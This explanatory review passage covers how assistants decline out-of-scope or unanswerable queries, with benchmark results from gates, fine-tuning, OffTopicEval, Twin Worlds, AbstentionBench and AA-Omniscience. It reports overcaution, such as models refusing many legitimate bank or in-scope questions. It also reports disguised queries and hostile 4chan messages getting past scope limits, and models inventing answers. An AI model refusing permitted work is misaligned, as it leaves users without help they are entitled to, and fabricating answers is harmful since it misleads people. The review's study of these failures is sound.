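2. A standard technique, principal component analysis, finds the directions along which these lists vary most. The researchers keep the top 200.
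3. They then choose a smaller number of directions, *m*, in one of two ways. They either keep the directions with the most variation, or use a statistical test to find the directions that best separate labelled in-scope queries from out-of-scope ones.
4. The gate projects each new query onto the chosen directions, which reduces its 768 numbers to *m*.
5. A small classifier accepts or rejects the query. The simplest version takes a majority vote among the labelled queries within a fixed distance, and rejects the new query if there are none.

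Suppose a new query's embedding has only three numbers, (1, 2, 2), and the gate keeps the directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The first coordinate of the projection is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, and the second is 2. If four of the five labelled queries near (2.2, 2) are in scope, the gate accepts the new query.

The statistical test in step 3 can help because the largest differences among the documents may be irrelevant to whether a question is in scope. For example, a railway's documents may differ most in whether they cover ticket prices or lost property, which doesn't help to separate railway questions from questions about cooking.

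The researchers tested the gate on four datasets covering 16 subjects, with equal numbers of in-scope queries and queries on other subjects. They also labelled 201 hostile messages that 4chan users had sent to a real COVID-19 vaccine chatbot. The table shows the accuracy of two versions of the gate, both using the statistical test, and three standard detectors. One of these detectors, ODIN, is a refinement of the highest softmax probability.

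| Detector | Numbers used per query | COVID-19 | Substance use | StackExchange | MS MARCO | 4chan messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate with majority vote | 13 | 98.5% | 94.4% | 91.3% | 87.6% | 76.1% |
| Gate with a trained classifier | 136 | 97.6% | 97.6% | 96.3% | 93.5% | 60.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 768 | 99.0% | 80.0% | 94.5% | 92.1% | 76.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 768 | 97.6% | 97.6% | 95.8% | 93.5% | 70.6% |
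| ODIN | 768 | 96.6% | 97.6% | 96.3% | 94.5% | 35.3% |

On the first four datasets, the gate was about as accurate as the best standard detectors. It uses far fewer numbers, but this saves little time, since the gate took 18 to 26 microseconds per query and the nearest-neighbour detector took 27. A more useful advantage is that people can inspect the chosen directions. One direction for COVID-19, for example, corresponded to questions about vaccine eligibility.

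Three other detectors in the study each scored exactly 76.6% on the 4chan messages. A detector that rejected every message would get the same score if 154 of the 201 were out of scope. A score of about 76% is therefore weak evidence that a detector can distinguish in-scope messages from out-of-scope ones.

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues compared the gate with a language model judge, GPT-4o, only on COVID-19, using 150 in-scope questions and 150 out-of-scope messages from 4chan. The gate accepted 134 of the in-scope questions and rejected 48 of the out-of-scope messages, for 182 correct decisions out of 300. GPT-4o accepted 126 and rejected 89, for 215 correct decisions. The researchers describe the two as comparable in overall accuracy, but the gate let through 68% of the out-of-scope messages, compared with 41% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o took about three seconds per query, so an operator might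 still prefer to screen every message with the gate, or use the gate first and send only doubtful queries to a judge.

### How off-topic queries affect the answers

The researchers tested how much harm off-topic queries do by letting a retrieval assistant answer all 300 COVID-19 queries and having people rate the answers from 1 to 5. Average relevance was 4.71 for in-scope queries and 4.37 for out-of-scope ones. Correctness hardly differed, at 4.43 and 4.38. In a smaller test on substance use, relevance fell from 3.03 to 2.31. Correctness fell from 4.33 to 4.09, a difference that could be due to chance.

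A typical off-topic query in these tests therefore got a true answer that didn't address it well. A subject gate can spare users such answers, but the ratings give little reason to expect it to prevent many false statements. The gate's mistakes were also fairly harmless, since the out-of-scope queries it wrongly accepted got more relevant answers (4.54) than those it correctly rejected (4.04).

### Training a model to stay within its scope

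An operator who can train an open model could teach the model itself to decline out-of-scope requests. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing this on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The paper defined scope by type of task, such as summarising or detecting toxic language, rather than by subject.

The simplest method was a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. It listed the tasks to accept and instructed the model to answer "I cannot answer that" to everything else. Fine-tuning used correct responses to in-scope requests and that refusal for all other requests. Direct preference optimization (DPO) used the same two kinds of response in pairs, with one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. A probe classified each request as in or out of scope before the model answered.

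The last method, Circuit Breakers, was originally a defence against harmful requests. It trains the model to keep its hidden states unchanged on in-scope requests and to make them as unrelated as possible to the original ones on out-of-scope requests. This disrupts the model's out-of-scope output, so an operator may have to replace garbled text with a refusal.

The table shows the results for Mistral 7B when six types of language task were in scope. The out-of-scope training examples were programming and mathematics tasks. The last column covers question answering and general requests, which were also out of scope but did not appear in training.

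| Method | In-scope requests declined | Programming and mathematics declined | Unseen types of request declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Fine-tuning | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| DPO | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Circuit Breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Fine-tuning, then Circuit Breakers | 7% | 100% | 54% |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% |

Fine-tuning was the best method for keeping the model answering in-scope requests, and it improved the quality of the answers. But it made the model worse than the system prompt alone at declining types of request it hadn't seen in training. This is probably because the out-of-scope examples weren't varied enough, as Yunis and colleagues found that fine-tuning generalised much better when they added more types of out-of-scope request. The number of examples mattered less, and most methods worked well with as few as 128. The probe and Circuit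 Breakers worked better than fine-tuning with a narrow set of examples, but the probe declined almost one in five legitimate requests here, and Circuit Breakers was very sensitive to its training settings.

An operator can't collect examples of everything people might ask, which is an argument for gates that learn only from in-scope text. Shaheen and Mendelson built a gate that checks for unusual transitions between features from one layer to the next. It needs no out-of-scope examples and, unlike the likelihood ratio they compared it with, no fine-tuned copy of the model.

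The gate and the likelihood ratio did better on different tasks. When newsgroup posts were in scope and film reviews were not, a gate that caught 95% of the reviews also wrongly flagged 62% of the posts with the 2B model and 34% with the 9B model. The likelihood ratio wrongly flagged less than 2%. When news articles on one of four subjects were in scope and the other three subjects were not, the 2B model's gate wrongly flagged between 3% and 51% of in-scope articles, depending on the subject, while the likelihood ratio wrongly flagged 67% to 80%.

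Some of the gate's errors on news articles come from questionable labels. When only business news was in scope, the gate accepted technology articles about Gateway's quarterly loss and Intel's profits. When only technology news was in scope, it accepted a business article about Microsoft's messaging software. An operator would probably want the assistant to accept such articles.

The studies used different data, so they don't show whether this gate generalises better than a trained model. The choice between them may depend on access to the model's internals, since some companies keep these private but offer fine-tuning.

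### Stating the scope in the instructions

The easiest way to limit an assistant is to describe its scope in the system prompt. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models follow such a description. It used system prompts for 21 assistants, including one for a bank and one for medical appointments. Each prompt set out the assistant's role, what it should and shouldn't handle, and a standard reply for out-of-scope queries. The study tested 20 open models in every role, and also tested some closed models.

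Each assistant received 50 in-scope questions and 3,351 out-of-scope exam questions in English, with versions of both in Chinese and Hindi. Most models refused far fewer of the exam questions when the researchers disguised them as in-scope requests.

The benchmark combines acceptance and refusal in an "operational safety" score. If *A* is the percentage of in-scope questions that the model accepts and *R* is the average of its refusal rates on plain and disguised out-of-scope questions, the score is their harmonic mean:

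score = 2*AR*/(*A* + *R*)

Qwen3 235B accepted 99.05% of the in-scope questions in English. It refused 99.32% of the plain out-of-scope questions and 28.70% of the disguised ones, so *R*, the average of the two refusal rates, is 64.01%. Its score is 2 × 99.05 × 64.01/(99.05 + 64.01) = 77.77. A model that accepted every question or refused every question would score 0.

Models with similar scores can have different problems. Mistral 24B scored 79.96, slightly more than Qwen3 235B, but it refused more than a quarter of the in-scope questions, while Qwen3 235B refused almost none. A bank that used Mistral 24B would turn away many customers with legitimate questions.

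Several open models struggled even with plain exam questions. Llama 3.3 70B refused 70% of them and Llama 3.1 8B only 25%. Turning on reasoning lowered Qwen3 32B's score from 71.6 to 34.2 but raised Qwen3 30B's from 65.1 to 88.6. The best closed models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 97.5 and 97.1. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to the assistants companies are deploying in late 2026.

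Lei and colleagues also tried adding a short instruction after each query. One version restated the policy by telling the model to focus on the system prompt again before responding. The other restated the query by telling the model to reduce it to its simplest form first. The table shows how each version affected the English scores and how restating the policy affected results on in-scope questions.

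| Model | Original score | Query restated | Policy restated | In-scope questions accepted, before and after restating the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.9 | 77.3 | 95.0 | 99.6% → 98.3% |
| Qwen3 30B | 65.1 | 83.2 | 91.9 | 84.6% → 86.2% |
| GPT-5 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 91.9 | 99.1% → 98.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 79.9 | 83.6 | 71.4 | 96.7% → 56.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.9 | 57.5 | 51.2 | 73.7% → 37.1% |

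Restating the policy raised Llama 3.3 70B's refusal of plain exam questions from 70% to 98%, with almost no effect on legitimate users. The same instruction made Gemma 3 27B refuse most of the questions it was supposed to answer. Results could also change with the language. In Chinese, restating the policy lowered Mistral 24B's score from 84.0 to 46.7, because the model then accepted only 30% of in-scope questions. Operators should therefore test such an instruction on real customer questions, in every language the assistant supports, before adopting it.

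### On topic, but not in the documents

A query can pass every subject check and still have no answer in the documents. If the assistant invents one, this may matter more to a company than an off-topic answer, since a customer is more likely to act on an invented refund rule than on the boiling point of water, and the company may be liable for the advice.

For *ELOQ*, Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues (2025) generated about 10,000 questions of this kind from 2,000 news articles. A language model listed the main claims in an article. The researchers hid a third of the claims at a time and had the model guess them without seeing the article. After several rounds, the list contained plausible claims that the article didn't support, and the model turned these into questions. One article reported that the American football player Justin Jefferson had recovered from an injury. The question generated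 from it was how his catching ability had influenced his team's decision to draft him in 2020, which the article doesn't discuss.

As the kayak example would suggest, the best of five document search engines ranked the source article first for 56% of these questions and in the top ten for 85%, even though the article didn't contain the answer. High similarity between a question and a passage is therefore poor evidence that the passage answers the question.

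The researchers gave each question and its article to six models and counted how often each model pointed out that the article didn't contain the answer. The table shows the results for three of the models.

| Model | Plain prompt | Prompt with two examples | Prompt that asks for reasoning and allows abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 13.9% | 62.4% | 61.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 62.1% | 77.9% | 79.5% |
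| Llama 3.3 70B | 71.0% | 82.0% | 92.0% |

Peng and colleagues attribute the larger models' gains with the third prompt to their reasoning ability. However, that prompt also includes an instruction, absent from the plain prompt, to say when the document doesn't contain the answer. Some of the improvement may come from this instruction alone. The test included only unanswerable questions, so it can't show whether the better prompts also made the models decline questions whose answers were in the article.

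Reading a model's hidden states was again more informative than asking it directly. A classifier trained on the hidden states of Llama 3.2 3B detected unanswerable questions about as well as Llama 3.1 70B did when asked. The models are from 2024 or earlier, but unlike many older tests, this one used articles newer than most of the models' training data, so the models could rarely answer from memory.

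### Checking whether the answer depends on the documents

A model can also ignore documents that don't contain the answer and rely on what it learned in training. If someone asks who runs a company and the documents discuss only its products, the model may name a former chief executive. It would give the same name each time it was asked, so a consistency check would miss the error.

One response is to check the passages before answering. "Sufficient Context", a method that Joren and colleagues introduced in 2025, scores whether the passages contain enough information to answer the question. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Worlds*, compared it with a method that tests instead whether the answer changes along with the documents:

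1. The model answers the question from the original passages.
2. A program replaces the names of people, places and organisations, as well as dates, with invented ones of the same type. It makes the same replacements in the question and the passages, and never uses one replacement for two different names.
3. The model answers the altered question from the altered passages, and the program changes any invented names in the answer back to the originals.
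4. The researchers repeat this with three sets of invented names. The score is the share of the three answers that match the original one, and the system abstains if it is below 0.6, so at least two must match.

Suppose a passage says that Maria Lund manages Leeds station, and an altered version says that Elian Voss manages Nova station. A model that uses the altered passage should answer "Elian Voss", which the program changes back to "Maria Lund". Now suppose the passage doesn't name the manager, and the model answers "Maria Lund" from its training data. That data doesn't include a manager for Nova station, so the model will probably give a different answer or decline when it is asked about the altered version.

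One of the paper's examples is a question about which position the footballer Gareth Bale played in his final season. The passage mentions only that he spent much of his career as a winger. The model answered "winger" five times out of five, and Sufficient Context gave the passage a score of 0.51, just high enough for the system to answer. When invented names replaced the real ones, the model answered "winger" once and found no information twice, so the score was 0.33 and the system abstained.

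The table compares the methods on GPT-5.1. None of the FaithEval questions have an answer in their passages, whereas the MIRAGE questions are answerable.

| Method | FaithEval questions declined | MIRAGE questions declined | MIRAGE questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 5.1% | 0.6% | 91.3% |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 16.4% | 1.8% | 92.5% |
| Sufficient Context | 70.7% | 49.6% | 44.7% |
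| Twin Worlds | 70.1% | 0.5% | 93.0% |

Twin Worlds and Sufficient Context declined about the same share of unanswerable questions, but Sufficient Context also declined half of the answerable ones. It declined less often with the other two models, at 14% and 22% of the MIRAGE questions. The small rise in right answers with Twin Worlds may come from a difference in prompts, since abstaining can't add right answers.

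Nguyen and colleagues also collected 200 unanswerable questions on which repeated answers agreed and Sufficient Context gave a high score. Twin Worlds declined 71% of them, compared with 11% for Sufficient Context and 9% for agreement. Changing the names therefore reveals errors that the other two methods miss. The comparison doesn't show which method is best overall, because the researchers chose questions on which the other two favoured answering.

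The method depends on replacing real names with invented ones. When GPT-5.1 had passages that mentioned the right names but didn't support the answer, its answers still matched the original 21.5% of the time with invented names. The rate was 47.5% when the replacements were other real names, probably because the model also remembered facts about those.

The method requires three extra answers for each question and works only when names matter. It can't test an answer about how to claim a refund if neither the question nor the rules contain names. It may also reject sensible answers that combine a document with general knowledge. For example, if a passage says a meeting took place in Lyon and the question asks for the country, replacing Lyon with an invented city makes the question unanswerable.

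### Does web search help or discourage abstention?

Searching a larger collection, such as the whole web, makes it more likely that some document contains the answer, but it also gives the model more material that is only loosely related to the question. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested both effects with 1,188 questions. Half were unanswerable because nobody knows the answer, the premise is false, or the question leaves out something essential. The models decided when to search, up to ten times per question.

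With a search tool for Wikipedia, nine models answered 68.8% of the answerable questions correctly, up from 55.5% without it. On the unanswerable questions, correct abstention fell from 53.6% to 47.7% (calculated from the rates for each model). Most of the fall came from one small model, Hermes 3 3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight dropped by an average of 2.5 percentage points.

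Live web search had a larger effect. The table gives the averages for the six models tested with every source. The figures without search are calculated from the individual results.

| Source | Answerable questions answered correctly | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 59.8% | 52.5% |
| Wikipedia | 71.4% | 50.2% |
| Live web | 72.3% | 46.5% |

Web search therefore increased right answers but also made the models less likely to abstain. On the answerable questions, right answers rose by 12.5 points. Wrong answers may have fallen by less, because some of the new right answers probably replaced abstentions. On the unanswerable questions, the models gave unsupported answers 6 points more often.

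If answering an unanswerable question is as bad as failing to answer an answerable one, web search does more good than harm as long as fewer than about two-thirds of the questions are unanswerable. If it is three times as bad, the limit drops to about 41%. Most assistants probably receive a smaller share of unanswerable questions than either limit, though an assistant for medical or legal questions may come closer.

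The type of question also affected how often the models abstained. They rarely abstained when a question left out something essential, and did so even less often with Wikipedia search (22.0%, compared with 27.7% without). One example is a question about the capital of Georgia, which could mean the country or the US state. A search easily finds a capital for either, which may make the question seem answerable.

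Xie and colleagues suggest that search discourages abstention because people write far more about what they know than about what nobody knows. Only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that the question had no answer. Models abstained 89% to 99% of the time when all the relevant documents indicated this, compared with 16% to 20% when all of them seemed to support an answer. The two groups of questions may also have differed in difficulty, so the documents may not explain the whole gap.

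When the researchers raised the search limit for OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19, the number of correct answers stopped increasing after about seven searches, but the abstention rate kept falling. GPT-4o mini also became less likely to abstain after a series of answerable questions in the same conversation, but not after a series of unanswerable ones.

When documents describing the questions as unanswerable were added to the Wikipedia collection, abstention rose by only 3.6 points, perhaps because the search often ranked those documents too low. Adding a few examples of appropriate abstention to the prompt worked better. The six models declined 63.4% of the unanswerable questions instead of 50.2%, while the share of answerable questions they got right fell from 71.4% to 69.6%. This increase in abstention more than offsets the average loss from Wikipedia search, and most of the gain in right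 answers remains.

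## Scoring assistants that are allowed to say they do not know

In the last experiment by Xie and colleagues, abstention rose and the number of right answers fell slightly. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much each right answer, wrong answer and abstention is worth. Plain accuracy gives credit only for right answers, so it rewards guessing. Other scores deduct points for wrong answers, and the choice of score can change which model ranks first.

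### Writing the questions and grading the answers

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience, in which models can abstain. The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe how the test works:

1. An automated system that uses OpenAI's GPT-5 takes facts from authoritative sources and turns them into questions with short, exact answers.
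2. The system rewrites or discards ambiguous questions. One draft asked which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Several cases would fit, so the system specified a Privy Council case from 2020. It also discards questions about the source itself, such as when someone last modified a software manual.
3. The researchers try the questions on models from many companies to make sure that the final set is difficult.
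4. Each model under test answers from memory, without documents or web search. The prompt tells it that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.
5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash compares each response with the reference answer and grades it as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

One question asks for the energy content of coal coke, a fuel, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. A reply of 25 is partly correct, and 28.0 is incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain without checking a source, the question counts as not attempted.

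Many assistants can search the web, but Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) argues that a model needs some knowledge to search well. If someone asks about MCP in a context where it clearly means Model Context Protocol, a model shouldn't search for "Multi Client Persistence".

### Three scores from the same answers

Suppose a model gives *c* correct, *p* partly correct and *i* incorrect answers, and abstains *a* times. If *N* is the total number of questions, the three scores are:

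accuracy = *c*/*N*

net score = 100(*c* − *i*)/*N*

hallucination rate = *i*/(*p* + *i* + *a*)

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that are not fully correct, so it is not the share of all answers that are wrong. A partly correct answer counts as zero in the net score, but it lowers the hallucination rate by increasing the denominator.

The table shows four of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in November 2025. The shares of wrong answers and the last two net scores are calculated from the rounded rates they published.

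| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, out of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | Just above 0 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 |

Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, narrowly ahead of GPT-5. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, and Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate. Haiku still gave more wrong answers than right ones because it could answer so few questions correctly.

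A model that abstained on every question would have scored a net 0 and placed fourth out of 36. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that a future version could deduct half a point for a wrong answer instead of a full point. No model came close to abstaining on everything, although one declined 58% of the questions.

The ranking also depended on the subject. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. Grok 4 Fast came 16th overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics.

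A model that often guesses can still have the best net score if it gets enough questions right. Gemini 3 Pro took first place soon after the test's launch with a net score of 13 and a hallucination rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Those figures imply that it answered a little over half of the questions correctly and got most of the rest wrong.

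The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 20 incorrectly, and abstains on the other 20. Its hallucination rate is 20/40, or 50%. If a later version correctly answers 10 of the questions the first abstained on, the rate becomes 20/30, or 67%, even though the model still gives 20 wrong answers.

### The leading models in December 2026

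In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with a 3,000-question version. It removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum reasoning setting, currently has the highest accuracy (79%) and net score (67), according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67, so it must have answered about 12% incorrectly. The other 9% of its responses were partly correct or abstentions, which don't affect the net score. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't fully correct, is therefore about 12/21, or 57%. Because the published scores are rounded, the true rate could be between 51% and 63%.

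Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium reasoning setting, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) puts the rate at 4.2% and describes it as the lowest among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly, so Carbon's accuracy is at least 45%. Three settings of Fable 5.2 have the top three net scores, 67, 65 and 64, so Carbon's net score can't be above 64. With a hallucination rate of 4.2%, its accuracy is therefore at most about 65%.

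The table compares Fable 5.2 with Carbon at each end of that range. All the figures are calculated except Fable 5.2's accuracy and net score.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Wrong, out of right and wrong answers | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 13% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, if its accuracy is 45% | 45% | 2.3% | 52.7% | 5% | 43 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, if its accuracy is 65% | 65% | 1.5% | 33.5% | 2% | 64 |

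Fable 5.2 gives many more right answers, but a definite answer from Carbon is much less likely to be wrong. If each wrong answer cancels out *L* right ones, Fable 5.2 scores 79 − 12*L*. Carbon scores 45 − 2.3*L* or 65 − 1.5*L*, depending on its accuracy. Carbon would score higher if *L* is above 3.5 in the first case or 1.3 in the second. These thresholds assume that the models would answer the same questions whatever the penalty, but a model that knew the penalty might abstain more or less often.

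Artificial Analysis uses yet another formula when it includes this test in its overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis counts accuracy and the hallucination rate separately, with accuracy getting twice the weight:

combined score = (2 × accuracy + (100 − hallucination rate))/3

By this formula, Fable 5.2 scores about 67, while Carbon scores between 62 and 75, so either could be ahead. A model that always abstained would score 33, because it would never hallucinate. GPT-5 would score slightly less, 32, with the rates it had on the original questions.

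The leading models change quickly. On an earlier Artificial Analysis leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest net score, 44, with an accuracy no higher than 65%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%, but a net score of 43. Astra ranked first on net score because it gave fewer wrong answers.

The reasoning setting may also affect the results. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Carbon had a higher hallucination rate than Google's earlier Gemini 4 Argon when it launched in October. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported Carbon's launch results at the high setting. At the medium setting, Carbon now ranks just ahead of Argon.

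Some very small models also have low hallucination rates. LFM3-1.7B is third, with 8%, and MiniCPM5-1B was first on the earlier leaderboard, with 1%. Judging by their names, they have between one and two billion parameters, so they probably decline most of the questions.

### AbstentionBench and questions without an answer

Every question in AA-Omniscience has a right answer, so it can't test whether a model notices a false premise or a missing detail. Kirichenko and colleagues designed AbstentionBench to cover such cases. They reviewed 82 existing datasets, kept 17 and created three more, for a total of over 35,000 questions.

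The new datasets pair mathematics and science problems from well-known tests with copies that leave out everything before the final question. A problem about a shopper who has $20 and spends $5 might be shortened to "How much money does she have left?" The full version tests whether the model can solve the problem, and the shortened version tests whether it notices that it can't answer the question.

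A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each reply was an abstention. The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Kirichenko and colleagues also measured precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, but it was generally high, so they concentrated on recall.

They tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models did well on questions that nobody can answer but struggled with the other types. Even Qwen 2.5 32B, one of the two best models on average, had persistent trouble with subjective questions and with questions that had missing details or false premises.

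Larger models were not much better at abstaining. Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had almost the same average recall. More accurate models abstained more often on mathematics problems with missing details, but less often on questions whose answers had changed since training.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested versions of Tülu 3, an open model, from successive stages of its training. Fine-tuning and then preference training improved abstention on most types of question, but recall on questions with missing details dropped sharply during fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that the training data may have contained few such questions. Abstention got worse in the last stage, when the developers rewarded the model for answers that a program could check.

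Training a model to reason had a similar effect. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they came from. One was a version of Llama 3.3 70B that DeepSeek had trained to reason, and the other was s1.1, which came from Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models did worse even on mathematics and science, where reasoning training helps most, and they often made up the missing information.

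Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy on answerable problems. But its abstention stayed about the same on one set of shortened problems and got worse on another set of unanswerable problems. Varying o1's reasoning effort had mixed effects, so the pattern may not hold for every reasoning model.

Expressions of doubt appeared more often in the models' written reasoning than in their final answers. The researchers suspect that training had rewarded definite answers too strongly. A system prompt that described when to abstain raised recall in both ordinary and reasoning models without significantly reducing precision.

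The models in this study date from early 2025 or before, so the results are weak evidence about current assistants. The models that Xie and colleagues later tested still declined only about half of the unanswerable questions. Recent models score high on AA-Omniscience but may still have this weakness, because a model can know many facts and still accept a false premise.

### Telling a model how wrong answers count

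A net score makes guessing worthwhile whenever an answer is more than 50% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues point out that this threshold doesn't suit every question. A made-up expansion of an acronym usually does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a right answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last, but they don't specify how much worse a wrong answer is.

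Kalai and colleagues propose including the scoring rule in the question, an approach they call an open rubric. For example, if the rule is that a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, the model should abstain when it is less than 50% likely to be right. For an ordinary accuracy test, the prompt would include an instruction to make a best guess. The same model could then guess on one test and abstain on another, as students do in exams with different marking rules.

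The prompt can also specify a reward for abstaining instead of a penalty for errors. If a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns *t* and an error earns 0, a model should answer only when its probability of being right is above *t*. This is the threshold in Chow's rule, with *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*). Subtracting *t* from each score and dividing by 1 − *t* gives the penalty version. With *t* = 0.75, the three scores become 1, 0 and −3.

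To test the idea, Kalai and colleagues used the SimpleQA questions and a simple method for reducing hallucination:

1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model judges whether the two answers are consistent.
3. If they are, the system gives the first answer. Otherwise, it says "I don't know".

The experiment compared results with and without this check, and with and without a stated scoring rule. When the rule gave no credit for abstaining, the model chose the better of its two answers rather than abstain. The table gives scores out of 100, first without the check and then with it.

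| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Net score, rule not stated | Accuracy, rule stated | Net score, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

With no stated rule, the check lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. But it also prevented many errors. For Gemini 3 Pro, the share of wrong answers (accuracy minus net score) fell from 28% to 9%, while the share of right answers fell from 71% to 61%.

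When the rule was stated, the check improved every score in the table and also helped with penalties of 3 and 9 points. Kalai and colleagues conclude that open rubrics consistently encourage developers to adopt such methods. But the check also raised the net score when the rule was not stated, so penalising wrong answers would have been enough to favour it. The gain in accuracy with a stated rule came from a different procedure, which chose between two answers when they disagreed instead of abstaining.

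Stating the rule helped even without the check, raising GPT-5's net score from 5 to 18 and Grok 4's from 2 to 22. When the rule favoured guessing, stating it also raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 37% to 46%, which suggests that this model had been withholding some correct answers. Stating the rule requires only an extra instruction in the prompt, whereas the check requires a second answer and a judgment for every question.

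An open rubric can also make accuracy a fairer comparison of what models know. Without one, o4-mini had higher accuracy on SimpleQA than GPT-5-mini, which abstained much more often. When Kalai and colleagues told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini scored higher, with 21.8% to o4-mini's 20.2%.

The same figures suggest that GPT-5-mini had been abstaining on questions it would mostly have got wrong. Telling it to guess reduced its abstentions from 63.2% to 1.5%, but correct answers rose by only 5.8 percentage points. If its other answers stayed about as accurate as before, fewer than one in ten of the extra guesses were correct.

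Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask a question. A model that follows stated penalties well might still misjudge the stakes when someone just asks for a lift's weight limit. A test could measure that judgment by varying the penalty with the context and leaving it unstated, but its designers would have to decide how harmful each error is.

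### When the grader makes mistakes

All three tests use a language model as a judge, and its mistakes can affect the results. Kirichenko and colleagues found that their judge agreed with human labels 88% of the time. If it were equally likely to misjudge abstentions and answers, a model that never abstained would be scored as abstaining 12% of the time, and one that always abstained would be scored as abstaining 88% of the time. Some models scored close to 0% or 100% on particular datasets, so the judge's errors must be less common on some kinds of reply than on others.

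If the judge made errors at the same rate for every model, the models would look more alike than they are. A true fall of 24 percentage points in abstention, for example, would appear as a fall of about 18. Such errors are therefore unlikely to have created the gap between reasoning and ordinary models. The judge could have contributed to the gap if it missed more abstentions in reasoning models' replies. The human labels don't rule this out, because they covered only replies from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, neither of which was one of the reasoning models compared.

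Graders of factual answers have a different problem, because they must decide how close an answer has to be. Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed with human graders more often than three other models did. But the examples in its instructions are inconsistent. A reply of 100.2 million is correct when the reference answer is 100 million, but 28.1 million is only partly correct when the reference answer is 28 million, because it gives more detail than necessary. In another example, 1.75 metres is acceptable for a person's height when the reference answer is 1.73.

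Such inconsistencies matter most when models have similar scores. Regrading 1% of a model's answers from partly correct to correct raises its net score by one point, as much as the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Larger differences are probably more reliable. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the grading models for its Intelligence Index in August, scores rose slightly but the rankings stayed largely the same.

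Graders can also favour long answers. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that language models used as graders sometimes mark long, incorrect solutions to mathematics problems as correct. A test graded this way rewards a model for writing a plausible argument when it should have abstained.

### Recognisable questions and memorised answers

Unanswerable questions are sometimes easy to recognise from their wording, as Wagner found with SelfAware. This may partly explain the near-perfect results on questions that nobody can answer. The mathematics problems in AbstentionBench have a similar weakness, because the unanswerable versions are made by deleting the beginning and are therefore much shorter. A model could learn to abstain on short problems without understanding what was missing. That would inflate its score, so low scores are better evidence than high ones.

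Labels can also go out of date. Kirichenko and colleagues treated a question about current events as unanswerable if its answer had changed after the latest training cut-off among their models. A newer model may have learned the new answer and would then be penalised for giving it unless someone updated the labels.

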